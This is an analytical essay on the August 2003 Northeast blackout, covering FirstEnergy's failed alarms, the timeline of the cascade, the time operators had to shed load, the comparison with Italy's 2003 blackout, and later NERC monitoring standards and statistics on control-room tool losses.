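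Each desk had its own handwritten log, so operators had to walk over to a colleague's desk to see what was written there. FirstEnergy's telephone recordings suggest that calls were also spread across desks. The Task Force's notes list the early complaints about failed consoles and totals that would not update on channels 14, 8 and 15, and AEP's 15:19 call on channel 4. A channel may not correspond exactly to a desk, but the person who told AEP there were no alarms quite possibly had not heard about the failed consoles.

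FirstEnergy had no systematic procedure for briefing staff at a change of shift. At least one remote site changed shifts at 15:00. If the control room did too, the incoming operators may not have known about AEP's first call when the second one came.

Many other control rooms had a map board, a large wall diagram of the major lines and power plants. On a board with live data, everyone in the room could have seen that a line was open, without needing an alarm or a particular screen. NERC listed the lack of any such overview as a separate cause of the blackout. But if the board had depended on the two servers that failed that afternoon, it could have frozen as the paper charts did. Both servers were down when the Harding-Chamberlin line failed. To be reliable, the board would have needed a separate data feed or a visible sign that its data was old.

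FirstEnergy had also done little to prepare its operators for this kind of problem. It trained them through experience on the job and gave them no simulator training for emergencies. The Task Force also noted that training in how to identify bad data was infrequent. Operators who have practised only with working alarms have no experience of deciding whether to believe a caller or the log.

### What to do when two sources disagree

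The reliability coordinators had trouble comparing information too. While AEP's operator was describing one line failure after another to PJM, PJM's operator still saw power flowing on lines that had opened, because he was looking at results from a state estimator, which lagged behind the raw measurements on AEP's screen. He also did not know his display well enough to use the data available to him, and had to ask AEP what it meant when a value was highlighted in blue.

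PJM's operator then called MISO. NERC puts this call at 15:55 and the Task Force at 15:48. MISO's recorder was apparently off by seven minutes, which matches the difference, so 15:48 is more likely. PJM's operator reported that Star-South Canton had failed but did not pass on the other failures AEP had described. MISO's operator mentioned that Hanna-Juniper was out. They compared readings for Sammis-Star, which was taking up much of the lost flow. PJM had 1,378 and MISO had 1,109, and they wondered whether Star-South Canton had come back into service. They ended the call without agreeing on any action, and NERC described "an eerie lack of urgency".

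At 15:56 PJM called FirstEnergy and said it thought Sammis-Star was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Its control room had recognised its computer trouble fourteen minutes earlier, but an operator still thought that "AEP must have lost some major stuff." Investigators later found that FirstEnergy was using a limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure that combines ordinary and reactive power) for the line, while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076. The different limits do not fully explain the disagreement, because PJM's reading of 1,378 was above both.

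AEP called FirstEnergy with correct warnings, but no rule required FirstEnergy's operators to act when a caller reported a trip that their alarms had not shown. NERC found a similar gap between the coordinators, which had no effective procedure for handling a violation that one of them saw in the other's area. At the House hearing in September 2003, Ohio's governor, Bob Taft, called a system that relied on "courtesy calls" outdated, the Associated Press reported. He was right that nobody should have to depend on a neighbour's initiative.

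Under a workable rule, operators would treat a neighbour's warning as a possible alarm failure until someone had checked it against a source independent of the alarms. The rule would have to specify who makes the check and whom to call if the two companies still disagree. Some warnings would be false, but checking one usually takes a few minutes. MISO's confusion over the Stuart-Atlanta line ended with one telephone call to PJM, more than 20 minutes after MISO's operator had wrongly said the line was in service.

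FirstEnergy and AEP could have settled their disagreement in much the same way. MISO's breaker log presumably included the 14:27 trip at Star, but nobody at FirstEnergy asked MISO to check it. If MISO had found the trip in the log at 14:32, FirstEnergy's operators would have had good reason to suspect their alarms 33 minutes before the first major line failed.

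## How the time to act ran out

FirstEnergy lost its first major line at 15:05:41 and its fourth an hour and 16 seconds later, after which nobody could have stopped the blackout. All four were 345,000-volt lines that helped carry power from the south toward Cleveland and Akron. As they failed, a network of 138,000-volt lines serving the same cities picked up the load. The times and loadings below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

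| Time | What failed | Loading just before | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin (345,000 V) | 44% of rating | Tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper (345,000 V) | 88% of rating | Tree |
| 15:39 to 15:59 | Seven 138,000 V lines, one after another | Overloaded, some far above 150% of normal rating | Mostly sag into trees or wires below |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton (345,000 V) | 93% of emergency rating | Tree |
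| 15:59:00 | Five more 138,000 V lines, all at West Akron | – | Breaker failure at the substation |
| 16:05:55 | Dale-West Canton (138,000 V) | 160 to 180% of normal rating | Tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star (345,000 V) | Above 120% of rating | Relay tripped on overload, with no short circuit |

After the first loss, the grid was no longer N-1 secure. If either the Hanna-Juniper line or the Perry nuclear plant had failed next, at least one other line would have gone past its emergency limit.

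Hanna-Juniper failed 26 minutes later, and almost 1,200 megavolt-amperes shifted to other lines. The load on Star-South Canton jumped from about 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating, though it stayed within its emergency rating. That line had already hit a tree at 14:27, and it tripped twice more before it locked out at 15:41:35. Each contact burned back the branches, so the line could carry power again until it sagged a little further.

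The 138,000-volt lines then began to sag into whatever was below them. As they disconnected, customers in and around Akron lost power, eventually about 600 megawatts of load. Dale-West Canton stayed in service for about 20 minutes while heavily overloaded. When it touched a tree, its power shifted to the larger lines, and Sammis-Star tripped two seconds later.

The Sammis-Star line's relay tripped because the apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current, had fallen as low as it would in a short circuit, although no tree was involved. The relay acted under its zone 3 setting, a backup that covers faults well beyond the end of the line and waits a second or two so that closer relays can act first.

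### From Sammis-Star to the blackout

For three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, the grid held steady. Power now reached Cleveland indirectly, through western Ohio and Michigan. At 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, two more 345,000-volt lines tripped in Ohio and cut off the routes from the south and west. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's grid jumped from 200 megawatts to 2,300.

The lines across Michigan began to open at 16:10:36. Within three seconds Detroit had lost its main links to the west of the state, and Cleveland had lost its last 345,000-volt line to Pennsylvania. Both cities were still drawing power, and the only major path left ran through Ontario. Power surged anticlockwise around Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Detroit. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700.

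Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as they would to a short circuit and opened the lines. By 16:10:45 Ontario, New York and New England had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. The isolated area had too little generation for its customers, and it broke into smaller electrical islands, each of which had to balance its own supply and demand. Most of New England did so, as did an island in western New York serving about 5,700 megawatts of demand. Just before 16:12 Ontario lost 22,500 megawatts in an outage that included Toronto and Ottawa. By 16:13 the cascade was essentially over.

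The Task Force counted sixteen 138,000-volt lines that failed in northern Ohio between 15:39 and 16:09. After Sammis-Star failed, zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with a similarly long reach, opened another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Generators tripped even faster, with 29 units lost between the failure of Sammis-Star and Cleveland's separation from Pennsylvania, about one every ten seconds. Another 50 tripped in the next six and a half seconds, seven to eight a second. The remaining 431 tripped after the islands had formed.

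### Why a slow failure becomes a fast one

The cascade accelerated partly because, when lines share a load, each failure adds more to each remaining line than the previous failure did. Suppose five identical lines share a load and each carries 60 percent of its limit. If one fails, the other four carry 75 percent each. A second failure raises that to 100 percent, a third to 150, and a fourth leaves the last line carrying 300 percent of its limit.

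Overloaded lines also fail sooner the greater the overload. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, built a simulator that calculates the temperature of each line from

d*T*/d*t* = *rF*² − *kT*

Here *T* is how much hotter the line is than the air, *F* is the current, and *r* and *k* set how fast the line heats and cools. At a constant current the line approaches a final temperature of *rF*²/*k* above the air. If it starts at *T*₀ and touches a tree at *T*₁, the time it takes is

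*t* = (1/*k*) ln[(*rF*²/*k* − *T*₀) / (*rF*²/*k* − *T*₁)]

Suppose a line has settled at its normal current and will touch a tree at the temperature it would eventually reach at 110 percent of that current. If 1/*k* is 15 minutes, the line never gets hot enough at 105 percent. It reaches the tree in just under 10 minutes at 120 percent, in less than 3 at 150 percent, and in about a minute and a half at 180 percent. On real lines, these times vary a great deal with the wind and the height of the trees, which is why Dale-West Canton could last 20 minutes at such a high load.

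In the simulator used by Song and colleagues, a line whose current jumps from its normal rating to its highest rating takes 60 seconds to trip from overheating, but a relay that measures apparent impedance waits only half a second. When they removed one line from a small test grid with nine junctions, a relay opened a second line half a second later and split the grid in two. Another relay cut a quarter of the load at one junction 0.2 seconds after that, because the voltage there had stayed too low.

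They chose those delays themselves, so the example can't prove that real cascades speed up. Their comparison with a simpler model is more informative. That model calculates only the steady flows after each loss and leaves out fast swings in voltage and generator speed. The two models tended to agree about the early stages of a cascade but differed substantially later, which suggests that these swings matter most near the end.

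Until 16:05:57 on 14 August, lines mostly failed because they sagged, which took minutes. Then relays opened overloaded lines after a delay of a second or two. In the final phase, the surges were large enough to trip relays that have no delay.

The four major lines failed at uneven intervals of 26, 10 and 24 minutes. The last gap was long because the 138,000-volt network was carrying the diverted power and failing under it. An operator who followed only the largest lines would have thought the failures were slowing down after 15:41, while the grid was losing its last reserves.

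### How much time FirstEnergy had left

With *W* for the response window and *D* for the detection delay, the time left is

*L* = *W* − *D*

An action can succeed only if *L* is at least as long as *A*, the time needed to choose and carry it out.

The window for action opened when the Harding-Chamberlin line failed at 15:05:41, since the investigators' modelling found no N-1 violation before then. It closed when Sammis-Star tripped at 16:05:57, so the window (*W*) lasted about 60 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators recognised trouble on their own grid at about 15:45, a delay (*D*) of about 39 minutes. That left about 21 minutes, 9 fewer than the 30 the operating rule allowed for making the grid secure again. To have the full 30 minutes, they would have had to recognise the trouble by 15:36.

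The 30 minutes is a deadline, though, and operators can shed load faster. After the north-eastern blackout of 1965, the reliability council for New York, New England and eastern Canada adopted criteria for manual load shedding within ten minutes. If FirstEnergy had been able to shed load that quickly, 21 minutes would have been enough, and its operators could have learned of the trouble as late as 15:56. But FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its emergency plan, designed for shortages of generation, relied on calling out staff to switch groups of customers off and on in rotation. Nobody knows how long disconnecting a large part of Cleveland that way would have taken, but ten minutes seems optimistic.

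A detection time of 15:45 is also generous. At about that time, the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system. The operators had just confirmed that Star-South Canton was open, and by 15:56 they knew that Hanna-Juniper was out too. FirstEnergy says it discovered the loss of Harding-Chamberlin while looking into MISO's 15:36 call, but the investigators found nothing in the logs or transcripts to show that anyone knew of it before the blackout. Operators who know about only some of the failed lines are likely to underestimate how much load they have to shed, so *A* should include the time they need to find the rest.

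The other possible remedies were too slow or too weak. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power sales to relieve Star-South Canton. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the staff spent time confirming why this one was so large. The line locked out six minutes after the request. The cut would have made little difference anyway. By 15:42, 96 percent of the flow on Sammis-Star served FirstEnergy's own customers and transactions. Cancelling every other sale that crossed the area would have taken only 59 megawatts off the line.

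Load shedding was the only option FirstEnergy had left. It had no spare generation in the Cleveland-Akron area after it lost Eastlake 5. Putting the Harding-Chamberlin and Hanna-Juniper lines back into service would in theory have brought all the 138,000-volt lines within their emergency ratings, but the two restored lines would probably have tripped again because the trees were still there.

Nobody in the control room could have known how much time was left to act. It ran out at 16:05:57 because the Dale-West Canton line happened to touch a tree at 16:05:55. A little more wind might have delayed the contact, and a taller tree would have caused it sooner. The 30-minute rule gives operators a fixed deadline instead of one they can't calculate, but on 14 August it was too long. NERC pointed out that even a utility that met the deadline would have been late, because the Hanna-Juniper line failed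 before the 30 minutes were up.

### What the delay cost in megawatts

The delay also increased the load that FirstEnergy would have had to shed. The investigators modelled the grid shortly before Star-South Canton locked out and again just before Sammis-Star tripped. The table gives each amount of load shed as a share of the Cleveland-Akron area's 6,715-megawatt load that afternoon. Voltages are for the Star substation, as a percentage of the nominal value.

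| Moment | Load shed | Share of area load | Voltage at Star | Line loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15:41 | None | – | 91.7% | Star-South Canton, 91% of emergency rating |
| Before 15:41 | 500 MW | 7.4% | 95.6% | Star-South Canton, 87% |
| Before 15:41 | 1,000 MW | 14.9% | 96.6% | Star-South Canton, 81% |
| Just before 16:05:57 | None | – | 90.8% | Sammis-Star, 120% of rating |
| Just before 16:05:57 | 1,500 MW | 22.3% | 95.9% | Sammis-Star, 101% |

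Before 15:41, shedding 500 megawatts of load would have raised the voltage at Star above 95 percent, which the investigators considered the safe minimum. About 25 minutes later, reaching almost the same voltage would have taken 1,500 megawatts, even though the failing lines had already cut off some customers.

The early load shedding might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which was about to hit a tree for the last time, but the Task Force concluded that it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star. The Task Force's wording leaves some doubt about whether that would have taken 500 megawatts or the full 1,000. If 500 would have been enough, the delay tripled the load that had to be shed; if it would have taken 1,000, the delay raised it by half.

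The late option also left less margin. Even with 1,500 megawatts of load shed, Sammis-Star would have been slightly above its rating. The relay responded to apparent impedance. Using the voltage at Star as a rough guide, this was proportional to 90.8/120, or 0.76, without load shedding and would have been proportional to 95.9/101, or 0.95, with it. A rise of about a quarter would plausibly have kept the relay from tripping, and the investigators concluded that shedding this much load could have averted the blackout.

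A larger amount also takes longer to shed, so waiting both reduces *L* and increases *A*. If a control room can disconnect 100 megawatts a minute, shedding 500 megawatts takes 5 minutes and shedding 1,500 takes 15. With 21 minutes left and 1,500 megawatts to shed, the operators would have had only 6 minutes to work out what was wrong and decide to disconnect the load.

FirstEnergy's customers lost power anyway. Between 16:10:39 and 16:10:50, relays that respond to falling frequency automatically disconnected about 1,750 megawatts of load in the Cleveland area. Investigators thought disconnecting 1,500 megawatts would have been enough five minutes earlier, but by then Cleveland was losing its connections to the rest of the grid and had too few generators of its own, so the city blacked out. The 1,500 megawatts would have been about 2.4 percent of the roughly 61,800 megawatts lost in the whole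 blackout.

### Whether losing the alarms left no time at all

FirstEnergy still had some time to act after its alarms failed. The failure did not shorten the physical window of 60 minutes, because without intervention the lines would have tripped at the same moments even if the alarms had worked. But it reduced the time people could use, since the detection delay took up about two thirds of that window.

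Whether the remaining 21 minutes were enough depends on *A*. A utility that needed half an hour to shed load was already too late, but one that could do it in ten minutes still had time, provided its operators understood the situation and were willing to cut off customers.

The type of alarm would also have mattered. A status alarm for an open breaker would have reduced the delay to seconds. FirstEnergy had set its low-voltage alarms at 92 percent, and the voltage at Star was still 95.9 percent after Harding-Chamberlin failed. A voltage alarm there would probably not have sounded until after the second line had failed, at least 26 minutes into the window.

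After Sammis-Star tripped, better information would not have helped. The grid was steady for three minutes and broke apart less than two minutes later, so even a control room that could shed load within ten minutes would have been too slow. The Task Force wrote that the relays acted too fast for any effective response by operators or automatic equipment after 16:05:57. In another passage, it allowed a possible exception for automatic equipment, but not for operators. It wrote that relays set to shed load at low voltage, if northern Ohio had had them, might have acted as late as 16:09 and reduced the overloads that followed.

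The time to act ran out when it did partly because of how engineers had set the relays. The Task Force thought that if the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had not tripped so quickly, overloaded lines might have stayed in service until they sagged into something, and the grid might have deteriorated slowly for another 15 minutes to an hour. This is speculative because nobody can predict when a particular line will touch a tree. The amount of load to shed would also have kept growing. But another 15 minutes would have raised the time left after 15:45 from 21 minutes to 36, which is more than the operating rule gave operators to act, even if they had found out just as late.

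## Whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout

Until 16:05:57, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting enough load around Cleveland and Akron. With working alarms, its operators would have known that the grid was in trouble. The evidence is mixed on whether they would then have disconnected the load.

Just before the Harding-Chamberlin line failed at 15:05:41, the grid was within its limits. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled the grid as it was at that moment and found that it could survive any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. A working alarm processor would have alerted the operators to the loss within seconds, leaving them almost the full hour to respond.

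Industry rules also gave operators at FirstEnergy and MISO the authority and responsibility to disconnect customers if nothing else would keep the grid secure. FirstEnergy's written procedures for overloads and low voltage included disconnecting customers. The Task Force concluded that nobody followed those procedures because, for most of the afternoon, nobody knew they might be needed. Alison Silverstein, an adviser at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, said that if FirstEnergy had cut 1,500 megawatts, "it would have been a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

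If the alarms had worked, the operators would have learned at 15:05 that Harding-Chamberlin was out. If they had then run their contingency analysis, it would have shown that losing Hanna-Juniper next would push another line past its emergency limit, and the rules would have given them until 15:35 to fix that. But every line was still within its normal rating, and NERC found that FirstEnergy had no generation it could shift to solve the problem within 30 minutes. To meet the deadline, the operators would have had to black out part of Cleveland to prevent an overload that might never happen. Few operators would have done that, and they would more likely still have been on the telephone when Hanna-Juniper failed at 15:32.

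The second alarm would have been much harder to ignore. Two major lines were out, a third was above its normal rating, and 34 minutes remained. The operators actually recognised the trouble at about 15:45, with 21 minutes left and an incomplete list of failed lines. Working alarms would probably have given them 13 more minutes, a complete list of failed lines and less load to shed.

### What FirstEnergy did once it knew

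FirstEnergy shed no load in those last 21 minutes and never declared an emergency. NERC found that the company had no specific criteria for declaring one. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its operators had no simulator training and had never experienced a major disturbance. They were certified, but the exam covered little about emergencies.

The Task Force was inconsistent about whether the 21 minutes were of any use. It wrote in one passage that by 15:46 even a large cut in load might have come too late, but concluded in another that shedding 1,500 megawatts before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the blackout. NERC put the amount higher, at 2,000 megawatts (30 percent of the area's load) after Star-South Canton failed at 15:41, or 2,500 megawatts (37 percent) after the West Akron substation failure at 15:59. NERC later ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability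 to cut 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes, which suggests that FirstEnergy lacked this ability in August 2003.

FirstEnergy's operators failed to act after 15:45 partly because they had not recognized that the fault was on their own grid. They still had no alarms and thought that AEP had lost the important lines, so they had little reason to disconnect their own customers. Their inaction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that working alarms would not have prevented the blackout.

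### Why loading relief would not have helped

AEP is a better test, because its alarms were working. At about 15:33 its contingency analysis showed that losing Sammis-Star would overload Star-South Canton. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM for 350 megawatts of transmission loading relief, a procedure in which a reliability coordinator curtails the power sales that add to the flow on an overloaded line, starting with those that the parties have agreed can be interrupted. The cuts take 30 to 60 minutes because they are made by changing the sales schedule.

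AEP's request could therefore have brought relief no earlier than 16:05, a minute before Sammis-Star tripped. If FirstEnergy had made the same request as soon as Harding-Chamberlin failed, relief would have arrived between 15:36 and 16:06, after Hanna-Juniper had already tripped.

It would also have been slight, because the line was mainly serving local customers. AEP and PJM could have worked this out at the time. The Task Force did so with an industry program that calculates how much each sale contributes to the flow on a line, and noted that the program had been fully available that afternoon.

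The procedure's emergency level allows load shedding, but nobody invoked it. NERC found that operators and coordinators relied too heavily on the lower levels, which are meant for managing congestion in the power market, when they needed emergency action. By about 15:50, AEP and PJM were discussing what was plainly an emergency but still could not find a practical way to relieve overloads on the other side of the boundary.

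AEP made its request without knowing that Hanna-Juniper had failed, and it had no control over FirstEnergy's customers. Even so, its staff had a timely warning of a real overload and chose a familiar procedure that could not fix it. With working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators might well have done the same.

### The dispute over what caused the blackout

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups, and the alarm failure belongs to only one, FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own grid. The others were untrimmed trees, weak support from the reliability coordinators, and a failure by FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council to understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was. The Task Force treated the failure to shed load separately, as a result of these causes.

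If FirstEnergy had cut the trees, there would have been no major line failures for its alarms to report. The trees were a common cause that made three line failures so close together far more likely. Hanna-Juniper had the worst recent record of the three lines that hit trees, with six sustained outages in about two and a half years, none known to involve a tree. If all three lines had failed independently at that rate, the chance of the other two failing within 36 minutes of the first would have been about 1 in 37 million.

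Poor understanding of the grid would have made working alarms less useful. A low-voltage alarm would have sounded for the Star substation, but the modelled voltage there stayed above FirstEnergy's 90 percent minimum until the Sammis-Star line tripped. An operator who checked the voltage against that minimum would have found it acceptable until it was too late to stop the blackout.

The area was also closer to a voltage collapse than its operators knew. The Task Force calculated that if the Perry nuclear plant had failed that afternoon, about 150 megawatts of extra demand, or 2 percent, could have caused one. NERC agreed that this was dangerous but did not count it as a cause of the blackout, because a voltage collapse did not start the sequence.

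NERC looked for the decisions behind events such as the alarm processor's failure, and did not accept the failure itself as a cause. In this case, those decisions included the lack of any check on the alarms and the IT staff's failure to warn the operators or fully test the restarted system.

If the cause was the lack of a check that the alarms were working, rather than the faulty software, FirstEnergy could have kept that software and still been much safer. Operators who learned at 14:15 that their alarms had stopped would have had 50 minutes to arrange another way of watching the grid before the first major line failed.

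NERC counted a deficiency as a cause only if it was necessary for the blackout, and the causes together had to be sufficient. Of the nine causes it listed, one was the trees, and the other eight concerned what FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM could see or tell one another. NERC put FirstEnergy's inability to shed load quickly only on a secondary list of deficiencies. That is hard to justify, because NERC also concluded that automatic load shedding would very probably have kept the outage local, which makes the lack of such a scheme a necessary condition too. NERC's list of causes therefore overstates how much of the blackout was a problem of detection.

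GE Energy (2004) objected to press reports that blamed its software. It acknowledged that the alarms had not gone off, but said that the operators "had access to the accurate information". They largely did, but without alarms they did not know which equipment to check. GE's reply shows that the operators could have managed without alarms if they had known the alarms had failed. This supports NERC's view that the lack of a check on whether the alarms were working mattered more than the bug.

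In the same statement, FirstEnergy's chief information officer, Ali Jamshidi, said that events on one utility's system could not explain such a widespread outage. He was partly right, because relay settings elsewhere helped the cascade spread. But the investigators' modelling indicates that FirstEnergy could have prevented it from starting.

### Italy had the warning and still lost power

On 28 September 2003, about six weeks after the North American blackout, mainland Italy and Sicily lost power after a line in Switzerland arced to a tree. This time the operators knew about the first failure almost immediately. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, gives the following times.

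| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:01 | The Mettlen-Lavorgo line in Switzerland fails, and a second Swiss line, Sils-Soazza, becomes overloaded |
| 03:08 | A manual attempt to put the first line back in service fails |
| 03:11 | ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, asks the Italian operator GRTN to reduce imports by 300 MW |
| 03:21 | GRTN completes the reduction, which is too small |
| 03:25 | Sils-Soazza fails after arcing to a tree |
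| About 12 seconds later | Italy's remaining connections to the European grid have tripped |
| About 2½ minutes after that | The Italian grid collapses |

The response window was 24 minutes and the detection delay was close to zero. ETRANS and GRTN took 20 minutes to choose and carry out a response, so they finished in time, but they chose the wrong one. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into storage reservoirs. GRTN could have switched off those pumps, cutting demand by more than eleven times the amount ETRANS requested, without disconnecting ordinary customers.

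According to UCTE, the appropriate response was to shut down the pumps. Italy's operator would normally do so if ETRANS asked in an emergency, but the two had no written agreement to that effect. The operators did not know that Sils-Soazza could carry its overload for only about 15 minutes. ETRANS had one person on shift. The same two lines had failed together in September 2000, after which Switzerland, France and Italy agreed to warn one another by fax in an emergency. In 2003, ETRANS sent no fax and did not telephone the French operator.

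Switzerland's energy office, the SFOE, blamed Italy more, saying ETRANS had asked for the reduction immediately and the Italian operator had responded too slowly. UCTE's timeline does not support the first claim, since it puts the call ten minutes after the line failed. If a 300-megawatt cut was too small to remove the overload, a faster response would have helped only a little.

The Italian case shows that operators can know about a line failure, have time to respond and still lose the grid. It does not prove that FirstEnergy would also have failed, because ETRANS depended on an operator in another country, while FirstEnergy could have disconnected its own customers and had more than twice as long to do it.

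### How automatic load shedding works without an alarm

In under-voltage load shedding, a relay measures the local voltage and opens breakers if it stays below a set level for several seconds, disconnecting a block of customers that engineers chose in advance. The level is usually around 89 to 92 percent of nominal, though it can be higher. If the voltage keeps falling, the scheme disconnects another block. It does not need the control room's alarm software or an operator's decision, so it could have worked on 14 August even with FirstEnergy's alarms frozen.

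Parts of northern Ohio had relays that shed load when the frequency of the current fell, but they could not have acted early enough. The Eastern Interconnection shares one frequency, which stayed normal until about 16:09 because the network as a whole had enough generation. Voltage varies more by location, and it was falling around Cleveland and Akron well before the frequency changed.

NERC concluded that automatic under-voltage load shedding would, with "high probability", have confined the outage to the Cleveland-Akron area. It argued that people can't be expected to analyse a large, complex failure and respond correctly within a few minutes. The Task Force wrote only that such a scheme might have prevented the cascade if it had shed 1,500 megawatts before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

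The outcome would have depended heavily on the relay settings. At the voltages modelled for Star, a relay set at 92 percent would have acted at least 24 minutes before Sammis-Star tripped, but one set at 90 percent would not have acted. Relays at other substations might have measured lower voltages, but FirstEnergy could easily have set the whole scheme too low because its minimum voltage was 90 percent. NERC's estimate is reasonable only for a scheme based on proper studies of voltage collapse, which FirstEnergy had not done.

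Italy's 2003 blackout is another reason for caution, because automatic load shedding did not prevent it. After the country separated from the European grid, load shedding based on frequency briefly stopped the fall in frequency at about 49 hertz, but then more power plants tripped. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) reported that the scheme could not shed enough load to match the remaining generation. An under-voltage scheme in Ohio would have had an easier task, because it could have acted while the area was still connected to the rest of the grid and importing power.

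Operators in Ohio had to detect the problem themselves because FirstEnergy relied entirely on people to shed load before the cascade. With a well-designed automatic load-shedding scheme or properly trimmed trees, the grid would probably have avoided a wide blackout even with the alarms frozen. With working alarms alone, FirstEnergy would still have had the same limited equipment and untrained operators, so its chance of stopping the blackout would probably have been no better than even. If it had also been able to shed 1,500 megawatts in ten minutes, and its operators had practised doing so, the 34 minutes after the second line failed would very likely have been enough time to stop the blackout.

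## What the power industry changed, and how often control rooms still lose their tools

GE's patch fixed the alarm bug for the more than 100 utilities that used XA/21, and FirstEnergy was already planning to replace the system. Neither step ensured that operators would know if some other fault stopped their alarms. NERC's order that FirstEnergy be able to shed 1,500 megawatts in ten minutes didn't either, because it covered only how operators would respond to a problem.

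NERC had blamed FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own grid on missing checks, procedures and tools, not on the bug. To address the same weaknesses, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended better real-time tools for operators and reliability coordinators (Recommendation 22) and procedures for managing control-room IT (Recommendation 33).

### How an alarm monitor became compulsory

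In 2003 a utility could ignore NERC's standards without penalty. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The Task Force put mandatory rules with "substantial penalties" ahead of all its other proposals, and Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005. NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

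A mandatory rule about alarm failures took much longer. NERC began the project in 2009, after one of its task forces studied real-time tools, and appointed a new drafting team in April 2015. FERC approved the resulting standards in September 2016, 13 years after the blackout.

NERC's standard TOP-010, *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, applies to transmission operators, which run the lines, and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. Each must "have an alarm process monitor that provides notification(s) to its System Operators" when its alarm processor has failed. Another NERC standard, IRO-018, *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, requires the same of reliability coordinators. Together, the two standards would have covered FirstEnergy and MISO.

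According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), the monitor can be a program inside the utility's EMS, such as a heartbeat or a watchdog (a timer that raises an alert unless another program keeps resetting it). However, it must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor. The rationale says the drafters removed the word "independent" from the requirement for clarity.

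The requirement itself doesn't include that condition. A utility whose monitor froze along with its alarms would still break the rule, because nobody would get the notification. The standards rate this as a high-severity violation, one level below having no monitor at all, but the utility would discover it only after losing its alarms. A utility can show compliance with operator logs, printouts or system specifications, and neither standard requires anyone to stop the alarm processor deliberately to test whether the monitor detects the failure.

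### What the monitor would have caught in 2003

If FirstEnergy's alarm processor had sent a heartbeat signal every minute, and a monitor had alerted the operators after three missed beats, they would have known about the failure by about 14:18. That was 47 minutes before the first major line failed and 84 minutes before anyone in the control room recognised the problem. When AEP first called, at 14:32, the operators would already have known not to trust their alarm log. NERC thought that operators who knew about the failure would have been more receptive to such calls and could have asked MISO and the neighbouring utilities to watch FirstEnergy's grid more closely, though no procedure required them to ask.

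The monitor's design would have mattered a great deal. A monitor that checked only whether the alarm program was running would have missed the failure, because the program kept running all afternoon. A monitor on the same server as the alarm processor would have had to send its warning before 14:41, when that server failed. And if the monitor had reported the failure as an entry in the alarm list, the frozen processor would never have displayed it.

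The two standards also require procedures for judging the quality of incoming data. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must do the same for analyses such as state estimation. The table shows how both kinds of rule would apply to the failures of 14 August.

| Failure in 2003 | Would an alarm monitor have caught it? | Would the rules on data and analysis quality have helped? |
|---|---|---|
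| FirstEnergy's alarm processor froze | Yes, if well designed | No |
| FirstEnergy's IT staff did not warn the operators | Yes, because it alerts operators directly | No |
| MISO's state estimator stayed switched off for 93 minutes | No | Probably |
| MISO's flowgate tool used an outdated list of line outages | No | Probably |
| MISO's breaker alarms did not name the line | No | No |
| FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90 percent | No | No |

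The entries in the last column are no stronger than "probably" because each company writes its own criteria for good data and good analysis. A company could have a procedure that allowed its estimator's results to be two hours old, and that procedure would not have caught MISO's mistake. FERC seems to have considered bad data more dangerous than alarm failure. It had NERC raise the risk rating of the data requirement for reliability coordinators from medium to high, while the alarm monitor requirement stayed at medium.

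### How often control rooms lose their tools

NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counted 220 times in three years that a North American grid company lost some or all of its EMS functions for at least 30 minutes. An earlier count found 521 between October 2013 and April 2019, a little over 90 a year. Some of the yearly figures below are calculated from NERC's totals and percentages.

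| Function lost | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 48 | 36 | 19 | 103 |
| SCADA | 23 | 24 | 30 | 77 |
| Remote terminal units, data links between control centres, or generation control | 17 | 14 | 9 | 40 |
| All events | 88 | 74 | 58 | 220 |
| Median length in minutes | 60 | 60 | 62.5 | – |

Losing SCADA is usually the worst of these failures, because operators can no longer see which breakers are open or control them remotely. The median outage lasted as long as FirstEnergy had to respond in 2003. About one transmission company in ten reported a loss each year, and half of the 16 reliability coordinators reported one in 2018.

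The total fell by 30 between 2018 and 2020, but this is weak evidence that control rooms became more reliable, because the reporting rules changed during that period. Losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis account for 29 of the 30. Without them, the yearly totals are 40, 38 and 39. In April 2019 a new reporting standard took effect in the United States and several Canadian provinces. It requires a report only when a control centre completely loses its ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 minutes or more. A company that loses only its state estimator can still do both, so it does not have to report the loss.

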